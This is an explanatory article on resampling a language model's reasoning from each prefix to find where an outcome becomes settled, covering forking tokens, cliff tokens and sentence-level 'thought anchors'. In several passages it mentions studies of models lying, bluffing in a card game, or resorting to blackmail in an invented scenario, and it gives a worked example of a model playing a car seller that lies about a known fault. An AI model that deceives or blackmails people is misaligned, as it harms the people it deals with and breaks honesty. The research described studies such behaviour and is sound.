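# Resampling a language model's reasoning from each prefix to find where an outcome is settled

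## What does it mean for an outcome to be settled partway through a trace?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they give an answer or take an action. This written reasoning is called a trace, or chain of thought, and it can run to thousands of words. The outcome can be anything a model might do, such as giving a certain answer to a maths problem, bluffing at cards or telling a lie. Researchers use resampling to find out how far into the trace the outcome was still open. They cut a finished trace at some point, discard everything after the cut, and have the same model write the rest again many times. If half of the new versions end in a lie and half end honestly, the outcome was still open at the cut. If they all end in a lie, it was settled by then. Repeating this at different cuts gives a curve of how likely the outcome was at each point in the trace.

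All of this works only because a model's writing is partly random.

### How a model writes

A language model works in tokens, which are short chunks of text. For English, OpenAI puts a token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

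P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on everything before it. So a random draw early on becomes part of the input for every later draw.

Two settings control how random the draws are. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a temperature below 1 shifts probability toward tokens that were already likely. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the others and rescales what remains. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 11% and 4%. A temperature of 0.7 turns these into about 72%, 21%, 6% and 1%. A top-p of 0.9 then keeps only the first two, which together hold more than 90%, and rescales them to about 78% and 22%.

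Most token draws hardly matter, because the likely candidates are different ways of saying the same thing, but some matter a great deal. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that has to name the British head of state and begins by writing the current year. The answer will be Queen Elizabeth if it draws "2021" and King Charles if it draws "2024". A long trace contains thousands of draws, any of which could in principle change the answer like this, so one prompt yields many different traces and sometimes different endings.

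Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token, doesn't completely remove the randomness in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the outputs of models served over the internet still vary at that setting. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces some of the variation to tiny rounding differences in early tokens, which can grow into different reasoning. Even a perfectly repeatable run would show only one path, and wouldn't show how close the model came to taking another.

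### Cutting a trace and counting the endings

The base trace is the finished trace under study. A prefix is the prompt plus the base trace up to some point, and a continuation is new text that the model writes from that prefix until it reaches an outcome. For a base trace of m sentences, p(k) is the probability of the outcome given the prompt and the first k sentences. The outcome curve consists of the values p(0), p(1), …, p(m), where p(0) is how often the outcome happens when the model starts from the prompt alone.

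Nobody can compute p(k) exactly, because that would mean adding up every possible continuation. Researchers estimate it by counting:

p̂(k) = (continuations from prefix k that end in the outcome) / (all continuations from prefix k)

*The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) uses this estimate to study deception, with 50 continuations per prefix at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) samples 100 continuations per sentence at the same temperature and a top-p of 0.95. A lower temperature favours the likelier tokens at every step and could shift the whole curve, so p(k) describes a model at particular sampling settings.

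Counting also requires an outcome classifier, a procedure that decides which outcome each continuation reached. For a maths problem, a program can compare final answers. Merrill and Srivastava built five situations in which a program has access to the full truth and can apply the label itself. One is a card game where a player lays cards face down and announces their rank, and a continuation counts as deceptive if the announcement doesn't match the cards. Macar and colleagues studied an invented scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. No such check exists for that scenario, so they had another language model judge each response.

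A classifier's mistakes matter most when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of lies as honest and 5% of honest replies as lies. It would measure a true lying rate of 40% as 41%, which is a harmless error, but it would measure a true rate of 100% as 95%, making a fully settled outcome look as if it still goes the other way in one run in twenty.

With more than two possible outcomes, the curve becomes a set of lines, one per outcome, whose values sum to 1 at every cut. Bigelow and colleagues plot one line for each answer the model might give.

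### A worked example

Suppose a model plays a used-car seller, and a buyer asks about a fault that the seller knows of. Over many runs the model lies 40% of the time. Its reasoning always has three sentences:

- Sentence 1 restates the buyer's question and changes nothing.
- Sentence 2 takes one of two forms with equal chance. Form A is about the commission, and after it the model lies in 70% of runs. Form B is about the buyer's trust, and after it the model lies in 10%.
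- Sentence 3 states what the seller will reply, and this decides the matter.

The numbers fit together, since half of 70% plus half of 10% is 40%. There are four kinds of run, each with its own outcome curve for lying:

| Sentence 2 | Ending | Share of all runs | p(0) | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form A | Lie | 35% | 40% | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Form A | Honest | 15% | 40% | 40% | 70% | 0% |
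| Form B | Lie | 5% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 100% |
| Form B | Honest | 45% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 0% |

Suppose a researcher knows none of these figures and has a single trace, which has form A and ended in a lie. She draws 100 continuations from the prompt alone, and about 40 end in a lie (real counts would vary by a few either way). She cuts after sentence 1 and again finds about 40 lies. These continuations write their own second sentence, about half of them in each form, and roughly 35 of the lies follow form A and 5 follow form B. When she cuts after sentence 2, every continuation includes form A, and about 70 end in a lie. After sentence 3, all 100 do. These results match the top row of the table. Sentence 2 made the lie much more likely, but the outcome was not settled until sentence 3.

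She could not have learned this by reading the trace carefully. Three in ten runs with the same sentence about commission end honestly, but someone who saw only this trace, where a lie follows that sentence, would naturally conclude that the sentence decided the outcome. The trace would have the same wording whether p(2) were 70% or 100%, so she can't tell which it is from the wording. Someone reading a trace from the third row that ends in a lie would be even worse off, because nothing in it would show that nine in ten runs from the same sentence about trust end honestly.

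Sampling more runs from start to finish would solve the problem in this toy case. Out of 1,000 runs, about 500 would contain each form, and she could count the lies in each group. Real traces are too long and varied for that. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues studied maths solutions that averaged 144 sentences, and two independent runs of that length will rarely match word for word for long. Resampling avoids this problem by starting every run from the same prefix. Macar and colleagues accept that they can't recover the full distribution of possible traces, but researchers can sample continuations of one chosen prefix as often as the budget allows.

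The result applies only to one base trace. All four rows of the table come from the same model and prompt, but each gives a different curve.

### Three meanings of "settled"

From here on, unless stated otherwise, an outcome is "settled" at a prefix when nearly all continuations resampled from there reach it. The threshold for "nearly all" is a choice. Bogdan and colleagues treat an answer as converged once more than 98% of resamples agree. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), a study of problems with several valid solutions, uses 90%, which means at least 15 of its 16 continuations per cut must agree on a given problem. By this measure, the typical trace reached its final solution between 40% and 80% of the way through, depending on the model and the size of the problem. A stricter threshold could have moved those points later, but not earlier.

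Another meaning comes from an older test, in which a researcher interrupts the reasoning, makes the model answer at once, and checks whether that answer matches its final one. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied this test after every sentence of short chains of thought, which averaged about four sentences. On three of the eight sets of questions, the reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of test on much newer models to find the step at which the answer stabilises.

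Resampling lets the model continue from a prefix to its own conclusion instead of stopping it there. By 2024 researchers were already doing this to train models that grade reasoning. A common label for a step is the share of continuations from that point that end correctly (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026, *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*). In late 2024 Bigelow and colleagues resampled from every token of a response, looking for forking tokens, where swapping in another likely token greatly changes the mix of outcomes. In 2025 Bogdan and colleagues resampled at the level of sentences and introduced counterfactual importance, which compares the outcomes when a sentence is kept with those when the model replaces it with something different in meaning.

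An outcome can be settled before the answer is available, so a forced answer and a set of continuations can give different results. For example, a student who has chosen a sound method for a long multiplication will get the right product nearly every time if she finishes, but she can only guess if she is stopped before doing the sums.

Forced answers and continuations can also differ after the model has found the answer. Zhou and colleagues took 90 points at which a small reasoning model already had the right answer to a maths problem, and inserted a sentence stating that the model had made an error and that some wrong answer was correct. Forced answers straight after the insertion were right only 32.2% of the time, but continuations from the same prefixes ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, about as often as without the insertion. Someone relying on forced answers would have wrongly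 concluded that the insertion usually changed the final answer.

A forced answer that stops changing doesn't show that the outcome is settled either. In an experiment in *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, the model reasoned until four forced answers in a row agreed. Returning that answer was 13.7 percentage points less accurate than letting the model continue reasoning.

In the last meaning, an outcome is settled when it can be predicted from the model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes the text. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to make this prediction, and if it succeeds partway through the trace, they may describe the decision as already made. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report probes that predict whether a model will call an external tool, in some cases before the model has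 written any reasoning tokens.

An outcome can be predictable before it is settled. In the car example, a probe that only detected which form sentence 2 took could predict "lie" after form A and "honest" after form B. It would be right 70% of the time after form A and 90% after form B, so 80% overall, even though the outcome isn't settled after either form.

A probe may also be picking up something other than the outcome. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied puzzles where the model names several candidates as it reasons, using activations from just before it first named a wrong one. Their probes identified the candidate about to be named 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. With a different model, different questions and a different type of probe, they found the final answer easier to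 read than the next candidate, and they could not determine which of those changes caused the reversal.

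## How are the single tokens that change an outcome found?

An outcome curve with one cut per sentence can show that a sentence changed the odds. But a sentence may contain twenty randomly drawn tokens, of which perhaps only one mattered. Finding that token requires finer cuts and a look at the other tokens the model could have drawn. Bigelow and colleagues built their 2024 method, Forking Paths Analysis, to do this. They used it to test the forking tokens hypothesis, which holds that ordinary generated text contains forking tokens, where drawing another likely token would have greatly changed the outcome. The hypothesis is limited to likely alternatives because forcing a word like "coconut" into the middle of a sentence would derail almost any text, but the model would almost never draw it.

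### Trying the alternatives at every position

Bigelow and colleagues start from a greedy base trace, generated at temperature zero. Such a trace isn't a typical run, which alone can make its curve drift. At each position, they take up to ten of the most likely tokens, keep those with a probability of at least 5%, and append each one separately to the preceding text. They sample 30 continuations from each resulting prefix. A second language model then extracts the final answer from each continuation.

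Counting the answers gives a distribution for each candidate token, written o(t,w) for token w at position t. Averaging over the candidates gives the distribution for the position as a whole:

o(t) = Σ_w P(w | base trace before t) × o(t,w)

The value o(t) is the outcome curve at the cut just before token t. Suppose the model could continue with either of two tokens, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Answer A results from 27 of 30 continuations after the likelier token, but only 6 of 30 after the other. The probability of answer A in o(t) is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%. The base trace contains the likelier token, so the curve rises to 90% at the next cut.

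The token weights are needed because the researchers draw 30 continuations after each candidate token, however unlikely it is. The formula printed in the paper also multiplies each sampled continuation by the probability of its text. That would be correct if the sum included every possible continuation once, but likely continuations already appear more often in a random sample, so the extra weight counts their likelihood twice.

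Weighting samples by their probability can cause a large error. Suppose that after some token the model has a 50% chance of writing one text, which ends in answer A, and a 1% chance of writing each of 50 other texts, which all end in answer B. In 100 samples, about 50 end in A with a weight of 0.5 each, totalling 25, and about 50 end in B with a weight of 0.01 each, totalling 0.5. The weighted estimate for A is then 98%, although its true probability is 50%. With real text, the weighting favours short and predictable continuations, since every further token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. A few of the 30 samples could largely determine the estimate and make the curve jumpier than it should be.

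Bigelow and colleagues have posted only one version of the preprint, from December 2024, so the formula there has not been revised. They describe their results as weighted this way, but their code may have done something else. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, still mentions the continuation weight in its text, but its formula for the sampling error correctly weights only the tokens and treats the answers as plain counts.

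### Two tests for a fork

Estimates from 30 continuations vary by chance, so a change in the curve isn't enough to establish a fork. Bigelow and colleagues use one test on the curve o(t) and another on the distributions for individual tokens, o(t,w).

The researchers test the curve using change-point detection. They first reduce each position to a single number, the distance between the answer distribution there and the one at the start. They then fit a statistical model that represents this series as straight segments separated by abrupt breaks, and estimate the probability of each possible number of breaks, including zero. They accept that a trace has a change point if at least one break is more than nine times as probable as none, which means a probability above 90%. They call this ratio a Bayes factor, but it is actually the posterior odds, which equal the Bayes factor only if the two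 possibilities have equal prior probability.

Reducing the curve to a distance from the start can hide a change in the answer. Suppose three answers are equally likely at first, the curve then goes to 100% for answer A, and later it flips to 100% for answer B. The flip doesn't show up in the distance series, because both distributions are equally far from the start. *Forking Fast* avoids this by looking for breaks in the answer counts themselves. The 2024 software also tended to make the opposite error, finding breaks in the tiny wiggles of nearly flat curves. To counter this, the team tuned a noise setting by hand and added random noise to the series, so the number of change points depends partly on those choices.

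The other test, survival analysis, is about the tokens that the base trace did not take. At each position the researchers compare every candidate's answer distribution with that of the base token. They add up the probabilities of all the candidates that differ by more than a threshold, and this sum is the hazard, h(t). It is the chance that a fresh draw at that position would send the text toward substantially different answers. In the headline results the threshold is a distance of 0.6, which on a question with two possible answers means a shift of about 42 percentage points. Survival is the chance of getting through the first t draws without hitting any such token:

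S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

That is the standard formula. The paper prints a different one:

S(t) = 1 − h(1) × h(2) × … × h(t)

The printed formula gives the chance that at least one draw is harmless, which is a much weaker condition than every draw being harmless. With a hazard of 1% at each of 100 positions, the standard formula gives a survival of 37%, and the printed one gives practically 100%. The printed formula's value can never fall as the trace gets longer, but the survival curves plotted in the paper do fall, some to below 30%. The authors probably calculated survival correctly and made the mistake only when writing down the formula.

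Even the correct formula is easy to overinterpret because it multiplies hazards measured along the base trace, as if the model returned to that exact text after every harmless draw. A real run that words something differently continues from the new text, where the hazards may be higher or lower.

### Results on GPT-3.5

Bigelow and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-3.5 with seven tasks and aimed for 30 items per task. (For HotpotQA they also report sampling about 18 items at each of three difficulty levels, which would make more than 30.)

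| Task | What the model has to do | Items with at least one change point | Mean survival at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice algebra problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Solve school maths problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
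| HotpotQA | Answer questions that need several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

With about 30 items per task, differences such as 27% against 32% are too small to be meaningful, but the gap between CoinFlip and LastLetter is real. It arises because CoinFlip was easy for GPT-3.5 and most of its curves are flat from the first token to the last, while in many LastLetter curves the outcome stays uncertain until the model writes the final answer. The change point in those LastLetter curves marks where the answer is written, and the reasoning has no earlier turning point.

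The CoinFlip results also show that low survival can't simply mean that the answer is fragile. Mean survival on CoinFlip is only 0.20, lower than on LastLetter, even though the model mostly reaches the same CoinFlip answer wherever the researchers resample. This is a reason for caution about Bigelow and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the survival figures, that generated text has a low chance of avoiding a major shift in its likely outcomes. Across all the items, the researchers found no correlation between a trace's survival and its number of change points.

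These percentages are now mostly of historical interest, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and wrote a paragraph where current reasoning models can write many pages. The individual traces are still the clearest examples of a fork.

One HotpotQA question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common one when the researchers sampled from the prompt alone, and it remained so through the opening words of the base trace. At token 34, the trace instead named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and the sampled answers immediately converged on her. When the researchers replaced "Mia" with "Robin" at that position, the continuations gave completely different answers. The trace later placed Mia Sara in a film she wasn't in, but by then this error made no difference to the answer. Measuring the model's confidence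 only at the end would have given a value close to 100%, although it was around 40% at the first token.

A fork at a name is not very surprising, since the name is more or less the answer. A trace for a GSM8k problem about electricity use is more surprising, because both of its change points fall on an opening bracket. At the later one, the text had reached "weekly consumption", and the model could continue with a bracket or the word "by". The most common final answer was $3,528 after the bracket and $504 after "by". Both are wrong, and the correct answer, 21, had been the most common at the start of the trace but disappeared partway through.

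The bracket may change the outcome because it leads into a remark about units and then a different calculation, whereas "by" leads into a description of the next calculation. Resampling can't confirm this, because it measures only how the continuations end. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that forks in such unexpected places may mean the model doesn't plan its answer in advance but effectively settles it as it samples each token. They may be right, but two examples from one old model are weak evidence, and later work found that much of the apparent volatility in these curves is sampling noise.

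### Uncertain tokens that change nothing

Drawing 30 continuations for every candidate token at every position takes a lot of computation. A possible shortcut is to use the model's own probabilities, which show where several tokens were likely and require no extra sampling. But those positions may not all be forks, where the choice of token changes the outcome.

Often they aren't, and the formula for o(t) shows why. If the base token has probability q, then the curve moves at that position by

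(1 − q) × (outcome rate after the base token − average outcome rate after the other tokens)

In the earlier example this is 40% × (90% − 20%), or 28 percentage points, which matches the rise from 62% to 90%. The model's uncertainty about the token affects only the (1 − q) factor. If the model is equally likely to write "so" or "therefore", and both lead to the same answers equally often, the bracketed difference is zero and the curve doesn't move. If the model assigns 94% probability to a token and the only serious alternative reverses the outcome, the curve moves by 6 points at most. A change-point test would probably miss a move that small, although survival analysis would count the alternative as a hazard.

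The term "forking tokens" is used in two ways. Bigelow and colleagues use it for tokens that change the final outcome, while *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) uses it for roughly the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy, a measure of how widely the model's probability is spread over the candidates for the next token. A high-entropy token doesn't necessarily affect the outcome. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where the model's probability is split between "company" and "company's", though nothing depends on the choice. The method in that paper uses entropy only to shortlist tokens, then swaps them and runs continuations to see which swaps matter.

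*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens played any part in planning the solution, and that most of the rest varied only the phrasing, as "company" and "company's" do. The share of forks could differ, because a wrong digit can ruin an answer without being part of any plan. Still, Bigelow and colleagues found a similar pattern in the GPT-3.5 data, with almost no correlation between how likely a token was and how likely it was to be a change point.

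*Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's uncertainty to choose where to branch. The method generates one partial trace, picks a single position in it from the model's token probabilities, samples 32 continuations from there and takes the majority answer. In a comparison on 30 competition maths problems with one model, accuracy was 86.0% whether the chosen position had the highest entropy, the lowest score on the paper's confidence measure or the highest score on that measure. Sampling 32 complete runs from the prompt alone also gave 86.0%, so the majority vote probably hid any difference the branching point made on these problems, and the comparison doesn't show that uncertainty is useless for finding forks.

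Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) ran a more direct test in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*. They had five agents, all running on the same 7-billion-parameter model, spend 20 rounds discussing three options for financing health care and then reach a decision. The software always took the most likely token, and the researchers checked that they could replay the discussion exactly. They then picked positions where the top two tokens were nearly tied and others where one token was far ahead, and disturbed the model's activations for a single step at each. The disturbance changed the text within the next ten tokens in 11.8% of 5,120 attempts at the near-ties and in none of the 2,560 attempts at the other positions.

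So a small push can change the wording at near-ties. To see whether the new wording mattered, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion. All 15 still differed from the original in wording. Four led to a change in an agent's preferences or in the decision, and three discussions ended with a different final decision. The researchers selected these 15 cases, so three in 15 does not estimate how often near-ties matter in general. They also ran each branch only once, without random draws, so a changed decision shows that the branch can end differently but not how likely either ending is.

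### More samples and newer models

*Forking Fast* retested the forking tokens hypothesis on 100 multiple-choice questions, drawing 200 continuations per candidate where the 2024 study had drawn 30. The researchers cut at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for a small reasoning model whose traces are much longer. With this many samples, the curves became smooth almost everywhere, but a few sharp changes remained, sometimes at a single token. The researchers measured each change by how much probability moved from some answers to others in one step. By this measure, 35 questions had a change larger than 0.15, and 21 had one larger than 0.20. Single-token forks therefore exist, but large ones occur in only a minority of questions, at least for small models and fairly short answers.

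In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for one kind of fork, a token at which the chance of a correct answer drops sharply. They sampled one trace from each of seven models on each of 230 maths problems, then ran 64 continuations from every token. They called a token a "cliff token" if it lowered the estimated success rate by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling noise. In one trace, Llama-3.1-8B was factoring 1,092 into primes and wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3, and most continuations from that 7 ended in a wrong answer.

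Some of the steepest drops among thousands of noisy estimates will be flukes, so the drops need to be checked with fresh continuations. Ko and colleagues took traces that had ended wrongly and contained a cliff token, and resampled from just before and just after the first one. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of school maths problems, 60% of the new continuations from before the token were correct, compared with 23% of those from after it. If all the cliffs were flukes, the two rates would have been roughly equal, so many of these cliffs are genuine.

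Ko and colleagues classify some cliff tokens as "deterministic", meaning that the model gave the token a probability above 99%. By the formula above, such a token can lower the true success rate by less than one percentage point, because the model would almost certainly have written it anyway. But a token counts as a cliff only if the measured drop is at least 18 points, so these drops must be almost entirely sampling noise or an artefact of how the team ran the continuations. Deterministic tokens make up 9% of the cliff tokens for the smallest Llama model and 48% for Qwen3-8B. Ko and colleagues take the higher share in larger models as a sign that errors shift from unlucky draws to near-certain ones as models grow. If these drops are mostly noise, though, the trend shows only that false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged tokens in larger models, not that their errors arise differently.

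Some of the 2024 change points are doubtful by the same arithmetic. Bigelow and colleagues note that many of the tokens their model most confidently labelled as change points were ones GPT-3.5 was very likely to write. The true curve can't jump far at such a token, so either the detected break was a position or two away from the real one, or the jump came from noise or the faulty weighting.

A genuine cliff doesn't always settle the outcome. Of the 358 traces in which Ko and colleagues found at least one cliff token, 32.4% still reached the correct answer. In one of these traces, from Qwen3-4B on a competition problem, the success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. Neither token was the arithmetic mistake itself, a wrongly calculated 443. The model then wrote "But wait" and began to correct its work, and the success rate rose to 0.80.

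## How is the importance of a sentence measured?

Cutting a long trace at every token takes a lot of compute. Bogdan and colleagues note that a trace has ten to thirty times fewer sentences than tokens. Traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations per sentence took about 14,400 continuations per trace. Cutting at every token would have taken between 144,000 and 432,000, even without trying any alternative tokens. A sentence also tends to state one complete idea, which makes it easier to say what a replacement changed.

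The team described their method as quite similar to Forking Paths Analysis, except that it cuts at sentences and targets reasoning models. On hard multiple-choice questions, a reasoning version of Llama-3.3-70B wrote about ten times as many sentences as the ordinary version prompted to think step by step. Long traces give the model room to correct mistakes, so a wrong token that would ruin a short answer may do little harm. Researchers can also sort sentences by function, such as planning or calculating, which is hard to do with tokens. The team suspected that reasoning models organise their writing around plans more than ordinary models do, but said they had no evidence for this.

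### Comparing answers with and without the sentence

Bogdan and colleagues measure a sentence's importance by drawing 100 continuations from the prefix that ends just before it, so that the model writes a replacement, and another 100 from the prefix that ends just after it. Each set of continuations is used in two comparisons, because the runs that keep sentence 12 also replace sentence 13.

They then compare the two sets of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

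D(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

Here P(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a when the model replaces the sentence, and Q(a) is the share when the sentence stays. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical.

Suppose a problem has the right answer 19 and the common wrong answer 20. With the sentence replaced, 40% of runs end in 19 and 60% in 20. With the sentence kept, 80% end in 19 and 20% in 20. The divergence is

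0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ −0.28 + 0.66 = 0.38

This number is never negative, so a sentence that hurts the model's chances can score as high as one that helps. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, add that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it. Suppose half of the runs are right with or without the sentence. Without it, 40% of runs give the wrong answer X and 10% give the wrong answer Y. With it, 10% give X and 40% give Y. The divergence is 0.42, higher than for the sentence that doubled the accuracy.

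Du and colleagues instead use the advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning. For sentence k, it is p(k) − p(k−1), the change in the outcome curve at that sentence. It is +40 percentage points in the first example and zero in the second.

Zero counts are another problem for the divergence. If answer 20 turns up in even one of 100 runs without the sentence and in none of the 100 runs with it, the formula divides by zero and the score is infinite. The definition in *Thought Anchors* has no rule for this case. The usual remedy is to add a small amount to every count, but the score then depends on the amount. If 60 of 100 runs end in 20 without the sentence and none do with it, adding 1 to each count gives a score of about 2.1, while adding 0.01 gives about 4.9. Zero counts are common wherever an outcome is nearly settled, so the exact size of a very high score means little.

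### Counting only replacements that mean something else

Bogdan and colleagues call the plain comparison resampling importance, and they saw a different weakness in it. When the model replaces a sentence, it often writes much the same thing again, and we can't learn from such a run what would have happened if the model had written something different.

Suppose the model is right 90% of the time after a certain sentence. The model rewrites that sentence 100 times. Eighty of the replacements have the same meaning and also lead to 90% accuracy, while the other 20 take a different approach and lead to 30%. The average accuracy over all 100 is 78%, and its divergence from 90% is only 0.06. If we count only the 20 that take a different approach, accuracy is 30% and the divergence is 1.03. Bogdan and colleagues call this second measure counterfactual importance.

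In an appendix, they write that the plain score may overestimate the importance of sentences that the model would mostly have written again anyway. But equivalent replacements that lead to the same answers as the original can only bring the two distributions closer together, which lowers the score.

The two scores measure different things. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression that it always gets right. A step that computes one part of the expression is necessary, since a wrong value there could spoil the answer, but its advantage is zero because the model would have reached the right answer anyway. The filtered score could be high for such a step. The plain comparison is the relevant one for finding where an outcome settles, because it corresponds to the movement of the curve. The filtered score can be high at a sentence that the model nearly always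 writes, even if the curve is flat there.

The team uses a small embedding model to decide which replacements differ from the original sentence. The model turns each sentence into a list of 384 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists by the angle between them, and equals 1 when they point the same way. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8.

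The team chose 0.8 as the threshold because it was the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different. If a model almost always rephrased the same thought, a threshold set the same way would be higher, and half of the rephrasings would still count as different.

The cut-off may also underestimate the importance of calculations. Two versions of a multiplication that differ in one digit look almost the same, so the embedding model probably rates them as similar. The filter would then discard the replacement even though it makes the answer wrong.

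Filtering also leaves fewer runs to count. If only five of 100 replacements differ, one run changes the estimated accuracy by 20 percentage points. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten different replacements, and Du and colleagues raise the same objection.

### Which sentences score high

The main experiment used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek's larger reasoning model R1. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten competition problems from the MATH dataset that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, 20 in all. GPT-4o sorted the sentences in these traces into eight categories. The table shows six of these categories, and most of its examples come from a trace about converting a number to binary.

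| Category | Example | Share of sentences | Average counterfactual importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | "Let's try that approach to cross-verify." | 15.5% | High |
| Managing uncertainty, including backtracking | "Wait, is that always the case?" | 14.0% | High |
| Recalling facts | "Each digit represents a power of 16." | 20.1% | Low |
| Calculating | "So, 6×65536=393216" | 32.7% | Low |
| Setting up the problem | Restating the question | 2.4% | Fairly high |
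| Giving the final answer | "Therefore, the answer is…" | 0.7% | Lowest |

The team calls the high-scoring sentences thought anchors. The pattern also appeared in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It makes sense for a calculation to score low when a plan has already fixed it: once the model has decided to convert a number to decimal, nearly every run will do the same multiplications. Replacements for calculations did differ from the original less often than replacements for plans. (When the researchers forced an immediate answer at each sentence instead, calculations scored highest.)

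The averages come from only ten problems, each of which the model solves about half the time, so a sentence has plenty of room to raise or lower the chance of a correct answer. Later results agree only in part. Du and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B with 50 continuations per step, and called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of reaching the trace's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. With the model's thinking mode on, calculations and uncertainty management were among the steps most often consequential in correct responses. In incorrect responses, statements of the final answer were most often consequential.

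Several differences could explain this. Qwen3-1.7B is much smaller and may make more arithmetic errors. Du and colleagues also split the reasoning at blank lines instead of into sentences, counted steps above a threshold instead of averaging a divergence, and used no semantic filter. The subject may matter too. In *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a five-day course project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the method to legal reasoning and found that the anchors were mostly recalled facts. The claim that plans matter more than calculations may therefore hold only for these models and maths problems.

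Even where the general pattern for a category holds, the category is a poor guide to the importance of a single sentence. In one geometry trace that Du and colleagues examined, two steps began "Alternatively, maybe" and then raised the possibility of a mistake. One left the chance of the final answer unchanged, while the other identified a wrong sign in a point's coordinates and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

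Du and colleagues also tested whether other language models could identify the consequential steps by reading a trace. On their main test set, the best of four untrained judges scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Training raised the score to about half of that maximum for incorrect responses, but only to 10–20% of it for correct ones. So far, reading a trace is a poor substitute for resampling, especially for finding the step that led to a correct answer.

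### The base-16 problem

Bogdan and colleagues work through one trace in detail. The problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

The model starts with the shortcut and reaches 20 at sentence 8 (the numbering starts at 0). The share of continuations that end correctly falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, where the model expresses doubt and suggests checking for a leading zero. In sentence 13, it proposes converting the number to decimal and counting the binary digits from there, and the share of correct endings rises sharply. Sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace.

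At sentence 13, the model has not yet calculated anything that would give 19. It takes another 20 sentences to find that the number is 419,430 in decimal. This lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so the model concludes at sentence 41 that the number has 19 binary digits. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 would therefore not detect the turn.

The paper lists five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. In one, the model proposes converting the number to decimal first, and that run ended in a correct answer. In another, it notes that the first digit is 0110 in binary, which shows the crucial zero, yet that run ended in an incorrect answer. With only one run per sentence, these examples can't show how often either approach works. The decimal suggestion also means nearly the same thing as the original sentence, so the filter should remove it.

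The outcome in this trace settles some 60 sentences after the biggest jump. After reaching 19, the model identifies the conflict with its earlier 20, rechecks its arithmetic, and at sentence 66 raises the possibility that leading zeros don't count. At sentence 71 it still hasn't settled on which answer is correct. Sentence 73 is the first after which every cut yields only correct continuations.

### How one sentence affects another

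The final answer isn't the only thing a sentence can influence. Bogdan and colleagues use the same continuations to measure whether a sentence S makes a later sentence F more likely:

importance(S → F) = P(F appears | S kept) − P(F appears | S replaced by something different)

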